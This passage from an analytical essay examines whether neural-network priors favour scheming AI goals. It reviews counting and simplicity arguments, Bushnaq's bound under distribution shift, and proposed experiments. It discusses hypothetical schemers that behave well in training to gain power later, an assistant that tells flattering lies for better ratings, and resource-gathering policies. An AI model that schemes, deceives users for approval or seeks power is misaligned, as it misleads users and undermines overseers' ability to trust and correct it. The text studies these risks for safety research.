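Exploration that accounts for uncertainty therefore seems to need more information in the weights. This fits the posterior account, but the simplest networks were noisy rather than greedy, and noise makes an agent try both arms. The experiment also measured the return a network could achieve within a limit, not how much weight space greedy policies occupy, and the limit applied to distributions over weights rather than functions.

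No study appears to have compared the prior probabilities or local learning coefficients of greedy and far-sighted policies. The claim that agents are greedy because greedy policies fill more of weight space is therefore an inference from results about other kinds of functions.

A small experiment could test this. It would use the task with one known and one unknown arm, and 20 combinations of p, s and T, including some where the greedy and far-sighted rules disagree. Each rule corresponds to one string of 20 answers, "try" or "don't try". As with the 20-input labellings described earlier, sampling 100 million random networks would give a fair estimate of how probable each rule is before training, unless one of the rules is extremely rare.

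The next step is to train many networks from fresh random weights, with no pretraining and no discounting. If training includes only combinations where the two rules agree, both rules have zero regret. Under the posterior, the trained networks should follow the two rules in proportion to their prior probabilities. If the measured odds are 8 to 1, for example, there should be about eight greedy networks for every far-sighted one.

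The next step is to add combinations where the rules disagree and record how long the greedy networks take to switch. The switching time at one regret gap gives an estimate of β, and that estimate determines the predicted switching time at other gaps. Halving the gap should double the time.

The same experiment can test whether the posterior account or a shortage of useful examples better explains why networks stay greedy. In one version, exploring gains 1 unit of reward in 1% of episodes, and in another it gains 0.1 units in 10% of episodes. The average regret gap is 0.01 in both, so the posterior account predicts about the same switching time. If the shortage of examples is the main cause, the networks should stay greedy much longer in the first version.

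## Predicting learned goals outside the training data

If a network trains only on problems where the greedy and far-sighted rules agree, the data cannot determine what the network will do when the rules disagree. The same problem arises with goals. Suppose engineers train an assistant on 10,000 office tasks. Policy A does what the user wants, and policy B does whatever earns the best rating from the user. The two policies give the same answers on all 10,000 tasks, so both have zero regret. They differ only on a new kind of task, where a flattering lie would earn a better rating than the truth.

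The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't show which policy to expect, because it covers only new tasks from the training distribution. A weaker bound still holds if that distribution changes mildly. If no kind of task becomes more than c times as common as it was in training, the error rate grows at most c-fold, so a 1% bound becomes 5% for c = 5. But if a kind of task never occurred in training, no finite c is large enough, and the bound doesn't limit the error rate on it.

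Under exact fitting, the posterior odds between A and B equal their prior odds. To predict what the assistant will do on the new tasks, we would need to know each policy's prior probability.

### Counting goals

Most of the argument about what the prior favors has concerned *schemers*, models that behave well in training because this helps them gain power later. According to Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of a *counting argument*. A model that does its task for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any ambitious long-term goal, because good behavior in training serves nearly all of them. On this argument, more of the possible high-reward models are schemers, so training will probably produce one. The argument assumes that the model pursues goals, understands that it is in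 training and can earn nearly the maximum reward by scheming.

Carlsmith puts more trust in a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

Both versions leave out a factor. If N_s scheming policies and N_h non-scheming ones earn full reward, with average prior probabilities p_s and p_h, the posterior odds of a schemer are

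(N_s / N_h) × (p_s / p_h).

As with the simple and complex functions earlier, schemers can be far more numerous and still be unlikely overall if each one is improbable enough. The strict counting argument assumes that p_s/p_h is 1. The hazy version assumes only that p_s/p_h isn't small enough to offset the larger number of schemers, but it gives no evidence for this.

### The parallel with overfitting

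*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows the error that results from leaving out the second factor. Its example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every problem. About 10^430,096,561 of them fit the training set, and only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those gets more than half of the other problems right. By a counting argument, the network should therefore fail on new problems, but such networks generalise.

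Networks can learn functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on held-out examples. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training set and did no better than chance on other data. Ordinary training avoids such functions even though they are numerous. This fits the measurements of P(f), which show that a network's prior over functions is far from uniform.

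A function that is wrong on half of all addition problems fits 992 random training problems with probability 2⁻⁹⁹², or about 10⁻²⁹⁹. If the prior gives correct addition a reasonable probability, the data will eliminate nearly all the weight on such functions. Unlike these overfitted networks, a schemer makes no mistakes on the training distribution, so it fits every training set. Neural networks' success on test data is good evidence that their priors are uneven, but it doesn't show whether the unevenness helps or hurts schemers.

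Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument isn't enough to establish such a low figure, because it leaves p_s/p_h unknown. They do offer some evidence that p_s is small. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which may be bad at long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks are also biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must switch its behavior abruptly on a subtle sign that it could succeed. This evidence is reasonable, but nobody has turned it into an estimate of p_s. Language models also learn many abrupt switches, since a single "not" can reverse the right answer. The training data reward those switches, though, whereas scheming would have to arise without such help.

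### Counting programs or weights

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others reply that the correct argument counts programs or weight settings, not functions, and that this version does not predict overfitting.

To see why, suppose a program is a string of 100 random bits, and a toy computer ignores any bits it doesn't need. A function that needs 30 bits leaves 70 free, so 2⁷⁰ strings compute it and its probability is 2⁻³⁰. A function that needs 90 bits has only 2¹⁰ strings and a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰. Weighting all strings equally therefore gives simpler functions higher probability. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

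Byrnes applies the idea to goals by comparing two pieces of text, "The goal is" and "The goal is helpfulness". The first is shorter, and whatever random bits come after it can serve as the goal. We can turn this into a calculation. Let h be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and s the number of extra bits a model needs in order to scheme. If every other goal leads to scheming, the odds of a schemer are about

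2^(h − s).

With h = 30 and s = 10, the odds are about a million to one in favour. Swapping the two values makes them about a million to one against. Counting goals gives a rough estimate of h, since picking one of a million equally likely goals takes about 20 bits, but it doesn't help estimate s.

The participants disagree mostly about these two numbers. Byrnes thinks s is small for a powerful system, because we have already assumed that it can plan and understand its situation. He accepts that deception takes extra computation while the model runs, which would matter if the prior favours fast programs as well as short ones. Belrose and Pope's points about shallow networks and abrupt switches imply that s is large. Carlsmith finds the simplicity argument much less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because he expects a simpler goal to save little, which suggests a small h.

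The calculation also assumes that a model keeps its goal in a separate slot, which random bits can fill without breaking anything. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because the rest of the network would then have to store information useful for any goal, while a network trained for one kind of task can specialise and store less. In their view, "goal" is a label that people attach to patterns of behavior. If so, choosing the bits at random would usually produce an incompetent model rather than a competent one with a strange goal.

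In the posterior account, a goal's prior probability is the total prior probability of all the policies that pursue it, wherever the goal is stored. The account therefore doesn't need a separate component for goals, but the probability it assigns to a goal depends on which policies someone decides to count as pursuing it.

Results about programs do not automatically carry over to networks. Parity, for example, has a very short program but a very low prior probability in the networks researchers have measured. The goal "help the user" could likewise have a higher or lower probability in a network than its length as a program suggests.

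### Which space to count in

A later essay, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. All three methods treat the possibilities as equally likely, so "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

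The two-input neuron described earlier has the same ambiguity. The function that returns yes for 01, 10 and 11 has a probability of 1/16 if we count all functions, 1/6 if we count only those the neuron can compute, and 1/4 if we draw random weights. Here only the last probability corresponds to a real process, because engineers draw the initial weights at random. The posterior account therefore has a reply to the paradox, provided that training roughly preserves the probabilities from that draw.

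In the comments on the essay, one reader proposes this kind of count: of all the weight settings of an enormous transformer that produce a superintelligence, what share are friendly? He expects a vanishingly small share. The essay's author replies that a vanishingly small share of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs. Yet many intelligent animals have legs because evolution favoured them, so the raw count predicts poorly.

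The example works because legs affect survival, and training can similarly favor helpful behavior when that behavior affects reward. If two goals produce the same behavior throughout training, they earn the same reward, so the example gives no reason to expect the friendly one. However, a count over random weights leaves out pretraining, which changes how likely each goal is before anyone trains the model to be helpful.

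Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment in which training did separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game whose coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. A vast number of strange policies would also have fitted the new episodes, but training found the intended one. Byrnes answers that such agents are far too limited to scheme. In this game, an agent that simply goes right loses reward when the coin is elsewhere, whereas a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was.

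### Gathering resources as a simple policy

Elliott and colleagues suggest another way the prior might favour an unwanted goal. Suppose an agent trains in many environments. It would earn the most reward by recognising each one and acting in a way suited to it. But gathering resources, or gaining control of the environment, may help in most of them. One general routine for doing this may be simpler to represent than many tailored ones, so the posterior might give it more probability even if it earns less reward.

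The free-energy formula shows how much reward such a policy could give up. As an invented example, suppose tailored behavior for 50 environments adds 10 per environment to the local learning coefficient, while a general resource-gathering routine adds 100 in total. The simpler policy's coefficient is then 400 lower, and the posterior favours it as long as its extra regret per episode is below 400 ln n/n.

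| Episodes n | Largest extra regret at which the posterior favours resource-gathering |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.046 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0006 |

On these assumptions, more training removes the resource-gathering policy if it gets even slightly less reward than the tailored policies, but makes it more likely if it gets exactly the same reward.

Elliott and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and no experiment has tested it. The weak point is the claim that one routine is simpler, because gathering money in one environment and keys in another may require different skills, in which case the general policy would need tailoring too. A first test could use a set of small gridworlds with a shared resource and compare the estimated coefficients of agents that collect it in every world with those of agents that collect it only when it helps.

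They apply the same reasoning to reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A simple rule such as "longer answers are better" may predict the preferences almost as well as an understanding of quality would. The posterior would then favour the simple rule until enough examples contradicted it.

### A bound that allows the inputs to change

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves a bound that holds for inputs from any source, in any order, so new inputs don't have to resemble the training inputs. The learner predicts one yes/no label at a time, sees the correct label and updates by Bayes' rule.

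In the simplest case, some function gives every correct label and has a prior probability of 2^(−C). After any number of labels, the marginal likelihood P(S) is at least 2^(−C), because this function always fits. As explained earlier, log₂(1/P(S)) is the learner's total surprise over all the labels, so this total never exceeds C bits. Each time the learner gives the correct label a probability of ½ or less, the total grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most C times, however much the inputs change.

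Networks have continuous weights and output probabilities, so the full version allows a tolerance ε. Choose a reference setting of the weights, w*. Now let 2^(−C) be the share of the prior taken up by weights whose log-probabilities for both labels are within ε of those of w*, on every possible input. Then over N labels

total surprise of the learner ≤ C + Nε + total surprise of w*,

where each total is an expected value in bits. The proof is short. The near-copies of w* make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior, and each gives the N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives them. The marginal likelihood is therefore at least 2^(−C − Nε) times the probability under w*, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

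Bushnaq assumes that updating is exactly Bayesian and that a single process produces all the labels. His proof uses a uniform prior over a box of weights, but he says it works the same way for other priors, such as a bell curve. The bound is useful only if some setting of the weights, w*, predicts well on both the old and the new inputs.

The learner also has to see the new labels. Bushnaq's example is a classifier that learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. Suppose f is right everywhere, g is right outdoors and wrong indoors, and the prior makes g 1,000 times as probable as f. Outdoor photographs don't change these odds. On the first indoor photograph, the learner gives the correct label a probability of 1/1,001, a surprise of about 10 bits. It then sees the label, eliminates g and makes no more mistakes.

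But if the engineers stop training before the first indoor photograph, nothing eliminates g. A network drawn from the posterior would then get every indoor photograph wrong with probability 99.9%. The bound doesn't cover this case, because the frozen network never updates on the new labels. The bound limits how long a learner can keep a wrong goal while being corrected, but it doesn't predict which goal the learner has before the first correction.

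Even with updating, the size of C matters a lot. Bushnaq gives no value for any network and lists estimating C as an open problem. One suggestion is to estimate it with random walks like those used for the local learning coefficient. For a rough idea of the scale, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a chance of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Spread over 100 billion predictions, this adds only 0.012 bits to each. But a total of 1.2 billion bits would allow more than a billion wrong answers, and they could all fall on unusual inputs.

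The true value of C for such a model could be higher or lower. Scherlis and Belrose measured the region where outputs stay similar on average, while C requires close agreement on every input, which leaves less volume and makes C larger. Other regions of weight space that compute nearly the same function add volume and make C smaller. Bushnaq expects C to be smaller than the corresponding quantity for a fixed distribution, but this looks like a slip, because the stricter requirement raises C. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as extremely bright images, can reduce C.

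Bushnaq also asks whether a network's prior resembles a prior over short programs, since the argument about goals and random bits depends on this. He thinks programs can probably imitate networks with little added length. Some models, such as polynomials, can't imitate programs that efficiently. He tried to prove that transformers that write out their reasoning can, but his attempts kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.2, a 1,000-bit program would take 1,200 bits to specify in the network, making it 2²⁰⁰ times less probable than under the program prior.

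The gap between Bayesian updating and gradient descent also remains. *Proof idea*, Bushnaq's earlier sketch, treats gradient descent as an approximation of Bayesian learning that takes little compute. A commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, which discusses his slides, objects that the two are typically completely different algorithms, because gradient descent only searches locally.

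### Measuring simplicity before seeing the result

The best argument for using the posterior is that it replaces intuitions about simplicity with something researchers can measure. In a small network, they can do this by sampling random weights, as in the experiment proposed above for greedy and far-sighted rules. The result may contradict intuition, as it did for parity, and can settle a disagreement like the one about h and s, at least for that network.

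Nobody can yet measure the prior probability of a goal in a large model. Existing methods estimate the volume around one trained network, but a goal's probability is spread over every region of weight space where networks pursue it. Random sampling is infeasible for models that large. Researchers would also need a test for which goal a network has, and the test would have to identify a schemer even when it behaves perfectly in every situation they have observed.

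Without a measurement, the account can explain almost any result afterwards. If a maze agent goes to the usual corner when the cheese is elsewhere, we can say ignoring the cheese is simpler. If it goes to the cheese, we can say one rule for all mazes is simpler. Belrose and Pope make a related objection to simplicity arguments for scheming. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, calling a hypothesis simple only repeats that it is likely.

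A prediction made in advance avoids this problem. Suppose researchers estimate that corner-seeking policies are 1,000 times as probable as cheese-seeking ones among networks that solve every training maze. If training reproduces each probability to within a factor of ten, as it did for common functions in the MNIST experiment, corner-seeking agents should outnumber cheese-seeking ones by at least 10 to 1. Out of 110 trained agents, about 100 or more should go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. If only half did, either the estimate would be wrong or training would not follow the posterior, even if the corner-seeking policy seemed simple.
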